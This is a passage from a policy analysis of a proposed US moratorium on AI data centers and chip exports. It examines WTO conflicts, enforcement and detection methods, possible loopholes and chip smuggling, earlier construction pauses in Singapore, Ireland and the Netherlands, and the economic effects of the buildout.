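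Taiwan and South Korea have so far tended to cooperate with American controls. Taiwan's economy ministry plans to align its export rules with the US foreign direct product rule under a trade agreement with Washington, according to *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment* (Chuang, 2026). The plan is meant to stop chips from reaching China and other restricted countries through Taiwan. The moratorium bill would restrict Taiwan much more, because it would stop TSMC from supplying data centers in friendly countries and in Taiwan itself. South Korea would lose chips it is counting on. In October 2025, Nvidia agreed to supply more than 260,000 chips to the country's government and companies, and any still undelivered when the bill took effect could not go to AI data centers.

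### World Trade Organization rules

The ban would almost certainly conflict with the basic rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO). Article XI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's main treaty on goods, forbids members to prohibit exports to one another, with a few exceptions. Article I requires a member to give all others the same treatment, but the bill would favor countries with approved laws. The United States would need to rely on an exception to justify the ban.

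The security exception lets a country take action it considers necessary for its essential security interests, including in a "time of war or other emergency in international relations." The United States argues that each country may judge for itself whether the exception applies. A WTO panel rejected that view in 2019, in a dispute between Russia and Ukraine, and held that panels can check whether an emergency exists. Current controls on China fit the exception better than the moratorium bill would. Relations with Norway, a NATO ally, would be hard to describe as an emergency, and most of the bill's conditions concern jobs, utility bills and the environment.

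The United States could instead argue that the ban was necessary to protect human life, which Article XX of the GATT allows. The bill's findings about catastrophic AI risk would support this defense, but its conditions on union labor and wealth sharing have little to do with that risk. The closest precedent is a dispute over shrimp. In 1989 Congress banned shrimp imports from countries without a program to protect sea turtles "comparable" to the American one. The WTO's Appellate Body ruled against the United States in 1998, partly because officials had insisted on essentially the same program everywhere. Three years later it accepted a revised version that allowed different methods if they were similarly effective. A flexible reading of "comparable" would therefore help the moratorium bill. However, the United States already required its own fishing fleet to protect turtles, whereas here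 it would demand that other countries have laws it had not passed itself.

A WTO ruling against the ban would have little immediate effect. The Appellate Body has had too few judges to hear cases since December 2019, so a losing country can block a decision by appealing it. The United States did this after panels in 2022 rejected its security defense of steel and aluminum tariffs. American courts would still enforce the ban, because federal law gives statutes priority over the trade agreements. Other governments would be more likely to respond directly, with tariffs on American goods or limits on exports that American industry needs.

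## How a ban would be enforced and avoided

The federal moratorium bill gives the Secretary of Energy broad powers to investigate AI data centers, but it sets no fine or prison term for building one illegally. Officials could spot a large new campus fairly easily, but would have much more trouble detecting new chips in an old building or tracking hardware that had left the country.

### Reports, subpoenas and inspections

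The U.S. Congress bill would require the secretary to publish a quarterly report on each AI data center, covering at least eleven items, including energy and water use, greenhouse gas emissions, noise, wages, financing, and agreements with utilities. The number and type of chips are not among the eleven, but the secretary could add them. Otherwise, an operator could replace all its chips with faster ones and report the same energy use as before.

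The reports must also certify that each site has used no federal, state or local subsidies. Many existing sites could not meet that requirement, because most states offer data centers tax incentives. The bill sets no consequence for sites that fail to meet it.

The bill requires the secretary to report, but it does not order companies to register their sites or submit data. To get information, the secretary could issue subpoenas, require written answers and conduct inspections. These powers are not limited to data center owners, so a subpoena could also go to a chipmaker, a utility or a lender. If a company refused to comply, the government would have to ask a court to enforce the subpoena. An owner could probably turn away inspectors who lacked a warrant, because the Supreme Court held in 1978 that federal workplace inspectors generally need one to enter a business without consent.

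The secretary could also make "future permitting" depend on compliance. This power would probably cover only federal permits, such as those for filling wetlands or building on federal land. States and local governments issue most data center permits, and Congress cannot order them to refuse those permits. Being denied federal permits would matter more to a hyperscaler planning dozens of projects than to a company with one site and no need for a federal permit.

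### A ban without penalties

The government could still ask a federal court for an injunction, an order to stop work. Courts sometimes grant one even when a statute does not mention it. In 1960 the Supreme Court let the government seek an injunction against steel companies that were filling a river channel with waste, although the statute did not expressly provide for one in such a case.

Judges normally weigh the hardship an injunction would cause, but they have less freedom to do so when Congress has banned something outright. In 1978 the Supreme Court upheld an order halting a nearly finished dam in Tennessee because the dam would have destroyed the habitat of a protected fish. The government had already spent more than $100 million on it. Congress exempted the dam from the law the next year.

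A developer that ignored an injunction would be in contempt of court, and a judge could fine it for every day that work continued. Until a court issued one, the developer would risk losing the money it had put into the building but would owe no fine. Lying to investigators would be riskier, because making false statements to federal officials is already a crime punishable by up to five years in prison.

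The bill also does not address illegal sites that have already been completed. Because it does not ban operation, a developer that finished a site before officials noticed could argue that it was free to run the site. A judge might order a shutdown to undo the violation, but the bill does not require one.

Enforcement would depend heavily on who was president. Courts rarely force the executive branch to bring a case, and the bill doesn't let neighbors sue instead. An administration that opposed the moratorium could largely ignore violations. Even so, banks would hesitate to finance an illegal project that the next administration could stop.

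The export ban could carry stronger penalties if the Commerce Department wrote section 4 into its existing export regulations. Willful violators could then face up to 20 years in prison. *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that penalties for export violations are rising while government training for exporters has slowed.

### How officials would find a violation

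Requests for grid connections would give the earliest warning, because developers often file them years before they need the power. But many requests never lead to a building. *Resolved* cites one former Google grid engineer's estimate that speculative requests outnumber real data centers by five or ten to one. Connection requests would also not cover sites that generate their own power or operators that install new chips within their existing power supply.

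Electricity records can reveal a data center because its demand is high and nearly constant, while an office uses much less at night. But cryptocurrency mines have a similar pattern, and the Energy Department's statistics agency has identified 137 of them in the United States, some as large as 500 MW.

Building permits often include the electrical and cooling plans that an official would need to apply the bill's 20 MW test. Permits are less useful where a county doesn't require them, as in Hill County, Texas, or where a developer applies under the name of an unknown subsidiary. Replacing chips inside a finished building may not require a permit at all.

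Satellites can find large sites without anyone's cooperation. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examined how well this works for sites of different sizes, measured in chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100. They assume about 1 kilowatt per chip, half the round figure used earlier for newer hardware.

| Site | H100-equivalent chips | Visible cooling equipment | Detection by satellite |
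|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 10,000 | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Usually possible |
| 1 MW | 1,000 | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Difficult |
| 0.1 MW | 100 | Small units on a 12-meter container | Practically impossible |

Satellite images should reveal any new site big enough to meet the bill's 20 MW test. This is based on a single study, in which an image classifier found every site above 10 MW and missed all four below it. Infrared images can add evidence of heat, but no image shows whether a building's computers run AI. An official would still need an inspection or company records to prove that a small site was running AI "at scale."

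Small sites will also become more powerful. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) cites an estimate that chips' performance per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, a 10 MW site built three years from now could do about four times as much computing as one built today (1.6³ ≈ 4.1). The paper recommends tracking chips instead of buildings, partly because 5,000 H100s need only about 6 MW. Developers can also spread one training run over several small sites, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) identifies as a growing problem for inspectors.

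Chip sales records are the best way to detect upgrades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes collecting several years of records from chipmakers and distributors and comparing them with the sites that companies declare. But a record of who bought a chip often does not show where the chip went. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner, but has used public sources to identify the buildings that house them for only 15 percent.

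### Ways around the ban

The simplest way for developers to avoid the ban would be to finish sites before it took effect, because the words "commence or proceed" would cover unfinished work but not completed sites. Developers would have months of warning while Congress debated. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If that growth continued, a ban that took effect a year later would leave about 2.5 times as much computing capacity in operation worldwide.

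A developer could also divide a project among unrelated owners. For example, four investors could each build a 15 MW data center on neighboring lots and rent all four to one AI company. The buildings would count as one under the bill's common control wording if the investors belonged to the same corporate group. They would also count as one under the words "owned or operated" if the AI company ran all four sites. If each investor hired its own operator, the buildings would probably count separately and each would fall below 20 MW. The use test could still cover each building that ran AI at scale, so this arrangement is safe only if a court reads "at scale" to exclude 15 MW sites.

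Calling an upgrade maintenance would be harder to detect, and the bill's undefined word "upgrading" might not cover it. Suppose 5 percent of a site's chips fail each year, and the operator replaces them with chips that do three times as much work for the same power. The site's capacity would grow by 10 percent in the first year:

new capacity = 95% + (3 × 5%) = 110%

The operator could explain that the old model was no longer for sale. Neither its electricity bill nor a satellite image would show the change.

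Developers could avoid some state and local rules by building just below the megawatt limit. A developer could build a 49 MW site in New York, where the governor's order starts at 50 MW, or a 24 MW site in an Ohio town with a 25 MW limit. The federal bill would probably cover both, since each exceeds 20 MW and modern AI sites have dense racks or liquid cooling. Its capacity test includes "maximum rated power capacity" as well as peak use, so an operator could not avoid it by promising to run a larger site at half power. The federal limit would still give developers a reason to build many separate sites of about 15 MW, though a court might count them together if it found them "otherwise connected."

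A company could move training abroad. Section 3 of the bill does not mention sites abroad, so courts would probably apply it only to the United States. An American company could then build a data center in Norway. Section 4 would stop it from sending chips there, but it could use chips already in Norway or foreign hardware outside American control. The bill would not stop it from sending training data, software or a finished model there.

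Renting foreign capacity over the internet would avoid both halves of the bill, because the customer would build nothing and export no hardware. *Resolved* notes that under a construction ban, foreign companies could build data centers and lease them to American ones. BIS, the Commerce Department's export control bureau, concluded in 2009 that its export rules do not cover providing computing power through the cloud, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Wiley.

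The BIS rule of November 2026 narrows this freedom, but only for customers from China and other countries under US arms embargoes. An exporter now needs a license if it knows that its chips will go to a data center that provides such a customer with more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or roughly 760 H100s at about 15,800 units each. The rule would not affect an American company renting the same capacity in Norway. Congress could prevent that only by restricting what Americans may rent abroad, which the moratorium bill does not do.

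Section 4 would still limit the foreign capacity available to rent, because foreign data centers could no longer legally get most American AI chips. Renting abroad would therefore work best in the first years, or if smugglers kept supplying foreign sites with chips.

### Smuggled chips and location checks

Smugglers have already moved large numbers of AI chips past narrower export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that they had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of China's AI computing capacity. The 90 percent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would fill 66 sites of 10 MW. Epoch AI started from public allegations covering nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, lowered the total to allow for possibly false allegations, and raised it to allow for undetected smuggling. It then compared the result with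 reports from China's black market. The estimate depends heavily on the share of smuggling that investigators discover, which Epoch AI put at 10 to 80 percent.

Two cases account for most of the alleged smuggling by volume. US prosecutors have accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers through a front company. In the other case, Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The gap of about 50,000 does not prove smuggling, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

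Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate Banking Committee hearing on December 3, 2026, that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," after long denying that the company's most advanced chips were reaching China illegally. Huang testified that Nvidia had learned of a government investigation into Megaspeed in 2024 and had later discovered that Megaspeed did not want Nvidia to examine some of the chips. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Huang said Nvidia follows export rules but cannot control how its chips move through the supply chain.

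Five days later, the Justice Department unsealed an indictment alleging that a Chinese electronics executive working on Megaspeed's behalf had conspired to divert Nvidia servers to China (PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026)).

Trade records also suggest large diversions. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. C4ADS (2026), a research group that studies illicit networks, identified 50 diverted shipments of Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, worth an average of only about $270,000 each.

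Section 4 would probably make smuggling more common. Smugglers now serve mainly Chinese buyers, but under the bill AI companies in almost every country would have a reason to pay extra for American chips. Because the ban depends on how the chips are used, a buyer in Germany could also order them for weather forecasting and secretly train AI models on them.

The Chip Security Act is meant to help Commerce discover when exported chips have moved. One method it allows is a "ping," in which a server at a known location sends a chip a message and times the reply. Signals in fiber-optic cable travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so:

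maximum distance in kilometers = round-trip time in milliseconds × 200 ÷ 2

A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is no more than about 1,000 kilometers away. If someone moved it to Beijing, about 4,500 kilometers from Singapore, its reply would take at least 45 milliseconds. A smuggler could not make the reply arrive faster, so faking a nearby location would require stealing the secret key that identifies the chip.

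The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him that chip tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

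The bill does not guarantee that Commerce would use pings. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) points out that the version a House committee passed in March would also let Commerce rely on "periodic" inspections, which might give an operator time to move chips before inspectors arrived. Commerce would have up to a year to impose any requirement. Senators are considering the bill for the annual defense act. Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Banking Committee, signaled support for it and related measures on the day of Huang's hearing (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

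Location checks would be less useful for enforcing the moratorium than for enforcing current controls on China. They could show that a chip had left Germany, but not whether a chip still in Germany was running weather forecasts or training AI. The Chip Security Act covers only exported chips, so it would not help the Energy Department detect upgrades at American sites.

### Staff and budgets

The moratorium bill provides no money or staff for its reports and inspections. The Energy Department spends roughly $50 billion a year, but most of that goes to nuclear weapons, cleaning up former weapons sites, and scientific research.

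Inspecting the largest sites would still be manageable. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, which is probably an undercount. Even if the United States alone now had 1,000, inspecting each one once a year would take about 20 visits a week. Smaller sites would be harder to cover, because the use test has no minimum size and the department has no list of every building that runs AI.

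Companies could also sue to delay the reports. In early 2024, the department's statistics agency demanded electricity data from cryptocurrency miners under an emergency procedure that skipped the usual public comment. The industry sued, a judge temporarily blocked the survey, and the agency agreed to drop it and destroy the data it had received. The moratorium bill would give the department clearer authority to demand information, but a standard questionnaire for data centers would normally still need a public comment period.

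BIS has experience enforcing export controls but is much smaller. Its funded positions rose from 403 in 2013 to 585 in 2024, according to GAO, which audits the government for Congress. Its budget was $235 million for fiscal year 2026, and it asked for $450 million for 2027 (Torres (2026), in *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*). The request would fund 1,077 positions, including 290 more enforcement agents, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*. A Senate spending bill would provide $414.2 million (Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*).

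BIS would need this larger staff just to enforce the current controls, which apply to a limited set of countries. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, more than 700 for each position BIS has requested. Many of those chips stay in the United States, but Nvidia and other companies also ship large numbers. Section 4 would also require BIS to check how buyers in nearly every country, including Germany and Japan, used their chips and the ordinary servers and networking equipment that companies can now export freely.

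## What happened where construction was paused

Singapore, Ireland and the Netherlands all restricted new data centers before any American state did. Their governments acted because they were worried about electricity, land and water, not to slow down AI. Singapore and Ireland have since allowed new projects again on stricter terms, while the Netherlands made its limits on very large sites permanent.

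### Singapore, 2019 to 2022

Singapore's government paused data center construction through its control of land. In the five years before the pause became public, it had approved 14 data centers on industrial state land, with room for 768 MW of computing equipment. That was up from 307 MW in the previous five years, according to MTI's *Written reply to PQ on new data centres* (2021), an answer to parliament from the trade ministry. In 2019 the government told the industry that it would no longer release state land for data centers or allow their development on state land already in use. The ministry mentioned no exemptions by size or purpose. The pause lasted three years, during which officials studied how the industry could grow within the country's climate commitments, according to the communications ministry (MCI, 2024).

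Singapore's data centre capacity rose despite the pause, from about 1,000 MW in 2021, according to MTI's *Written reply to PQ on data centres* (2022), to more than 1,400 MW by February 2026, according to the digital ministry (MDDI, 2026). EDB's *Four data centre proposals selected* (2023) reports that in the first allocation after the pause, the government chose four of more than 20 proposals and awarded them only about 80 MW. Most of the increase therefore probably came from projects already approved when the pause began.

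Data center space in Singapore became scarce and expensive. The property firm CBRE reported a record-low vacancy rate of under 2 percent and monthly rents above $300 per kilowatt, compared with about $200 in Tokyo. By July 2024, Singapore's rents exceeded $330 (CBRE (2024)). CBRE also blamed a worldwide shortage of data center space, so the pause was not the only cause.

Developers now compete for a limited amount of new capacity in Singapore. The winners in 2023 promised liquid cooling, efficient equipment, more undersea cables and other local investment. The government has no fixed ceiling on total capacity but says it will stay within its resource limits (MDDI, 2026). Its provisional award of 200 MW in 2026 fell well short of what developers wanted, according to Business Today's *Singapore’s Capacity Constraints Steer Data Centre Growth In Malaysia* (2026).

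### Johor as a test of leakage

Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait from Singapore, had almost no data center capacity in 2020. By 2024 it had 397 MW in operation, according to *Data Center Boom in Malaysia* (2026), a study by the regional economic research organization AMRO. The property consultancy Cushman & Wakefield put operating capacity at 1,110 MW in the first half of 2026, with another 602 MW under construction (EdgeProp's *Johor leads APAC data centre boom Malaysia tops construction*).

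Some accounts give much higher figures for the early years. Yip's *Data centres at the core of Johor's digital economy push* reports a supply of 1,296 MW at the end of 2024. That matches the sum of existing and future supply in AMRO's data, so it is more than three times what was running.

Singapore's pause clearly sent some projects to Johor. AMRO concludes that it helped increase investment there, and The Star's *Singapore unlikely to draw large data centre investments* (2024) describes a rapid migration to Johor and to Batam, a nearby Indonesian island. How much of Johor's growth the pause explains is a harder question, but Singapore's approval figures allow a rough estimate:

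approvals lost during the pause ≈ (768 MW ÷ 5 years) × 3 years ≈ 460 MW

Even if all those projects had moved to Johor, they would account for less than half of its operating capacity in 2026. However, Singapore continued to ration capacity after 2022. At its old pace, Singapore would have approved about 1,075 MW from mid-2019 to mid-2026. It awarded about 280 MW in the 2023 and 2026 rounds, roughly 800 MW less. Singapore's restrictions as a whole could therefore explain much of Johor's growth, but only if nearly all the missing projects went there. The 800 MW estimate could be too low, because demand rose sharply with the AI boom, or too high, because the government considered the old pace unsustainable.

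Johor's other attractions, according to AMRO, included Malaysia's electricity prices, which were the lowest among five large Southeast Asian economies, plentiful water, and tax allowances of up to 100 percent of capital spending. Malaysia was also acceptable to both American and Chinese companies. *Behind Malaysia's Data Centre Boom* (Chai, 2026) finds that Chinese computing work in Malaysia may rival or exceed American work once shared facilities are counted.

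Some of Johor's sites are so large that they could hardly have fitted into Singapore. The data centers Singapore approved before the pause averaged 55 MW. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* puts a single Johor campus at 473 MW of power for computing equipment, about a third of Singapore's entire data center capacity. Most likely, Singapore's restrictions gave Johor an early start, and AI demand and cheap power then made Johor's data center industry much larger than the projects Singapore had turned away.

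Johor itself rejected about 30 percent of data center applications between June and October 2024, mostly because operators had not shown they would use resources sustainably. The Star's *Malaysia reins in data centre growth, complicating China's AI chip access* (2025) reports that power and water constraints, and American pressure over Chinese access to chips, had begun to slow data center growth there. The credit rating agency Fitch still expects much of the demand that Singapore cannot meet in 2026 to go to Johor, according to Business Today.

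### Ireland, 2021 to 2025

Ireland restricted data centers' access to the grid. In June 2021 its energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU), said a moratorium was not appropriate, but that November it told grid operators to offer data centers connections only if this suited the needs of the electricity system. The operators had to consider whether a site was in a congested part of the grid, could generate its own power, and could cut its demand on request. The law firm William Fry's *CRU Publishes Long Awaited Final Policy on Data Centre Connections* calls the result a de facto moratorium. It mainly affected greater Dublin, which holds 99 percent of the country's data center capacity, according to KPMG's *The value of data centres to Ireland* (2026), a report for the Irish government.

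The rules did not cancel existing connection contracts, and data centers' electricity use nearly doubled between 2021 and 2025. Ireland's Central Statistics Office (CSO) publishes the figures from meter readings:

| Year | Data centers (GWh) | Growth on previous year | Share of national use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 3,030 | 22% | 11% |
| 2021 | 4,012 | 32% | 14% |
| 2022 | 5,273 | 31% | 18% |
| 2023 | 6,339 | 20% | 21% |
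| 2024 | 6,973 | 10% | 22% |
| 2025 | 7,663 | 10% | 23% |

Growth in electricity use hardly changed in the first full year of the restrictions and fell by two-thirds over the next two. One would expect this if companies were filling buildings that already had connections and then began to run out of these. However, electricity use is only a proxy for capacity, because a finished building draws more power as customers move in. KPMG estimates that installed capacity was 1,543 MW in 2024 and that it grew fastest in 2020, before the regulator's decision. That is consistent with a complaint from the industry group Digital Infrastructure Ireland that grid applications had been frozen since early 2020.

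Some developers tried to avoid the electricity grid by burning gas. By February 2024, 11 data centers had contracts to connect to the gas network, with a combined maximum load of 2,100 MW, and 20 more had formally inquired about another 8,787 MW, according to a ministerial answer in Oireachtas' *Data Centres* (2024). The gas network operator had by then stopped signing new contracts while the regulator reviewed its policy. The regulator has since proposed that large new customers accept cuts in their gas supply when the network is under strain, according to Data Centre Review's *Data centres could have gas supplies cut under new Irish rules*.

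Other developers looked at the Irish Midlands (ABC News' *Ireland embraced data centers that the AI boom needs*) or went abroad. Ireland received none of a €35 billion round of Amazon data center investment in Europe in 2024, according to The Journal (2024). The limits may not be the reason, since Amazon already had about 30 data centers operating or planned in Ireland. Industry groups also had an interest in exaggerating the loss. One told the government that its members could invest another €3 billion around Dublin if policy allowed (The Irish Times' *Data centre restrictions driving investment to other countries says industry group* (2024)).

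Demand persisted despite the pause. Network companies surveyed the market at the regulator's request and found potential demand for about 5,800 MW beyond what data centers had already contracted, according to The Irish Times' *New data centres may need additional electricity supply* (2025). That is nearly four times the capacity installed in 2024, though many of the projects may never be built.

The regulator replaced the 2021 rules in December 2025. New data centers must provide generation or storage, on site or nearby, to match their maximum demand. Within six years, they must also meet at least 80 percent of their annual use with additional Irish renewable electricity (CRU). Sites below about 1 MW are exempt. The new policy has not reopened Dublin to new data centers. *New data centre connection rules*, by the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, reports that the grid operators' maps show Dublin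 as "currently entirely constrained."

### The Netherlands

The Dutch restrictions began locally in July 2019, when Amsterdam and neighboring Haarlemmermeer, home to one of Europe's largest clusters of data centers, stopped accepting new ones. Both municipalities began accepting them again about a year later, with designated zones and efficiency requirements.

In February 2022 the Dutch government barred municipalities for nine months from allowing new hyperscale data centers, defined as sites larger than 10 hectares and designed for at least 70 MW. It exempted parts of two northern municipalities, Het Hogeland and Hollands Kroon, where Google and Microsoft already had large sites. A permanent version took effect in January 2024. Developers can still build smaller data centers elsewhere if the municipality agrees and the grid has room, so the rule mainly steers the largest projects to those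 two areas.

The best-known project to be abandoned was a campus of about 200 MW that Meta planned in Zeewolde, a town east of Amsterdam. The town council had approved it in December 2021, before the national rule. Opponents of the project won the local elections in March 2022, and the Dutch Senate pressed the government not to sell Meta the state-owned land it needed. Meta withdrew that July. The case shows that political opposition can stop a large project, but it is weak evidence about the effect of the size limit.

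Dutch national figures on data centers are also a poor measure of the hyperscale rule's effect. Smaller sites could keep growing, and a severe shortage of grid connections held back new projects of every kind during the same years.

### State and local pauses in the United States

American evidence comes mostly from individual projects. The moratoriums in Oldham County, Kentucky, and Hill County, Texas, led some developers to drop their plans or leave, but neither case shows whether they built elsewhere. Most local moratoriums are too recent to have had much effect on completed capacity, because large data centers take years to plan and build. Aton found that the variety of new local rules makes projects slower and more expensive.

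The AI Now Institute, which supports a national moratorium, argues that developers respond to local opposition by moving to nearby places with weaker protections. It gives the example of a project that moved across the state line after meeting opposition in Memphis, Tennessee. It cites a report on a $20 billion data center that Elon Musk's xAI announced in Southaven, Mississippi, in January 2026.

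xAI's choice of Southaven is weak evidence about moratoriums, because Memphis had not imposed one. It is also not clearly a relocation, since xAI kept its existing Memphis data centers. The Southaven site was close to them and to a power plant the company was already using, and Mississippi offered tax breaks. Still, the example shows that a city can achieve little alone when people on both sides of a border share the same air.

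New York's order had been in force for less than five months by early December 2026, so it had mainly affected expectations. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist at Monument Advocacy, said in *‘I wouldn't call it panic’* (Long and Webb, 2026) that the industry worried less about New York than about the precedent. Developers now have to assume that any state could stop issuing permits. Such fears might reduce investment even in states with no moratorium, which a count of canceled projects would miss.

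### How trackers reach $64 billion or $156 billion

The most quoted totals come from Data Center Watch, a project of the security company 10a Labs. It uses public sources such as local news to find projects that face opposition, and adds up the investment the developers announced:

total = announced value of blocked projects + announced value of delayed projects

Its first total was $64 billion for May 2024 to March 2025, made up of $18 billion in blocked projects and $46 billion in delayed ones. It counted $156 billion for all of 2025. The two periods overlap, so adding the figures could count some projects twice.

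The $64 billion figure often appears without the dates it covers. *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026), a briefing by the law firm McGuireWoods, attributes it to the bans and restrictions that more than 100 local governments had adopted by August 2026. Most of the local moratoriums in Bommarito's survey date from 2025 or 2026, so they cannot have caused most of the $64 billion. Lawsuits, zoning refusals and public campaigns also block projects.

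These totals measure the value of disputed plans, not lost investment. Suppose a developer announces a $10 billion campus in one county, withdraws, tries a second county, withdraws again, and builds in a third. A tracker could record $20 billion in blocked projects, although the developer built everything it planned and lost only time and planning costs. A delayed project counts in full even if the delay lasts only a few months. Some projects in the totals would have failed anyway for lack of power, tenants or money.

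Announced values are also hard to compare, because some include the chips and others cover only land and buildings. The Johor campus cost about $38 million per megawatt by Epoch AI's estimate, and most of the cost of such a site is computing equipment, which a company that loses the site can install elsewhere. But trackers miss projects that developers drop before announcing them, so the effect of local opposition could be larger in some places than the totals indicate.

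### What carries over to a national ban

| Restriction | What it stopped | Projects already approved | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Data centers on state land | Apparently continued | Government began awarding limited capacity |
| Ireland | Grid connections that would strain the system | Kept their contracts | Regulator set new conditions |
| Netherlands | Sites above 10 hectares and 70 MW, outside two areas | Largely continued | Became permanent |
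| Federal moratorium bill | All construction and upgrading of AI data centers | Would stop | Would need an act of Congress |

The federal bill would limit growth sooner than the restrictions in Singapore and Ireland did. Computing capacity in both countries kept growing because approved projects could continue, whereas the bill would stop work on half-built sites the day it became law. Developers also could not avoid the ban by switching to gas, as they did in Ireland, because it would apply however a site gets its power.

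The United States would probably also find it hard to return to normal after a pause. Singapore's pause formally ended in 2022, but the government has released little capacity since. Ireland took four years to replace its rules, and Dublin is still closed to most new connections. In both countries an agency could reopen the market by itself, which no American agency could do under the federal bill.

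A US ban would differ most from Singapore's pause in leakage. Singapore's developers could move a short drive away to Johor, in Malaysia, while using the same undersea cables and some of the same workers. The United States' neighbors could not quickly absorb the projects a ban would displace. New York's queue alone is nearly 12 GW, more than ten times Johor's operating capacity. Even if only a quarter of those requests were serious, they would total nearly 3 GW, close to the 3 to 4 GW that AMRO expects all of Malaysia to have by 2029.

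Singapore and Ireland also let companies that built elsewhere send chips there. The federal bill would forbid this for American hardware, so a national ban would push less computing abroad than Singapore's pause did and would prevent more of it from being built at all.

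## Effects on investment and economic growth

A national ban would interrupt one of the largest investment booms in American history. Companies spend roughly $840 billion a year on data centers and the computers and communications equipment in them, according to *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman 2026). That is about 2.5 percent of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what the country produces. GDP would fall by much less than the spending, though, because most of the money buys equipment made abroad.

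### How much companies are investing

*Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that one GW of AI computing capacity costs about $41 billion. The estimate is five times the cost of a 200 MW campus for training AI models. Such a campus costs about $8.2 billion, with $2.2 billion for the building, $0.4 billion for power infrastructure and $5.6 billion, or about two-thirds, for computing equipment. The result, $41 million per megawatt, is close to the $38 million that Epoch AI estimated for the Johor campus.

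Van Nieuwerburgh, an economist at Columbia Business School, combines these costs with data on planned and actual projects. In the September version of the paper, companies finish 183 GW of capacity in the United States by 2032 and another 118 GW later. The first 183 GW would cost about $7.5 trillion, at $41 billion per gigawatt. Early spending on the later projects helps bring the total to $10.3 trillion, an average of 3.6 percent of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032. For comparison, the March draft puts railroad investment at 2.4 percent of GDP between 1865 and 1890, and interstate highway investment at 1.6 percent between 1956 and 1973.

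The total has changed considerably from one version to the next:

| Version | Capacity finished by 2032 | Investment | Average share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 200 GW | $8.2 trillion | 2.8% |
| September 2026 | 183 GW | $10.3 trillion | 3.6% |
| Later revision | 188 GW | Nearly $9 trillion | 3.2% |

*The 3 Percent Data Center Scenario Is Not a Forecast* (Greenstein, 2026), an article for the Technology Policy Institute, a think tank, gives these changes as one reason not to treat any of the figures as a forecast. Its main objection is that Van Nieuwerburgh calculates what a set of projects would cost if built, whereas a forecast would also have to estimate how likely companies are to build them, given shortages, prices, politics and competitors' decisions. Greenstein finds about half of the 3.2 percent plausible.

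Half of that would be 1.6 percent of GDP, which is less than companies already spend by Furman's broader measure. Spending could fall even without a ban. The consultancy Capital Economics expects AI investment to grow more slowly in 2027 and decline in 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026). Global projections also vary. *Data Centers* (Collyns 2026) cites International Energy Agency scenarios in which the world's data center capacity in 2030 ranges from 158 to 305 GW. A ban would cost the economy less if companies were going to build less anyway.

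### How GDP counts imported chips

Economists usually calculate GDP by adding up spending:

GDP = consumption + investment + government purchases + exports − imports

If an American company buys a $4 million rack of AI servers from Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $4 million, so GDP does not change. Imports are subtracted in calculating GDP because the investment figure includes goods produced in other countries. The wages of the electricians who install the rack do count toward GDP.

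Furman, an economist at Harvard, assumes that imports supply about 90 percent of the computers in the buildout, 80 percent of the communications equipment and 10 percent of the construction, or 75 percent overall. By the third quarter of 2026, spending in these categories exceeded its 2015–2022 trend by 1.3 percent of GDP. Imported equipment accounted for about 1 percentage point of that, so the spending directly added only about 0.3 percent to GDP.

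The buildout also depends heavily on imports. Imports of AI-related products have grown 73 percent since 2023, while all other imports have grown only 3 percent, according to a study by the Federal Reserve economist Michael Waugh that Fortune (2026) reported in April.

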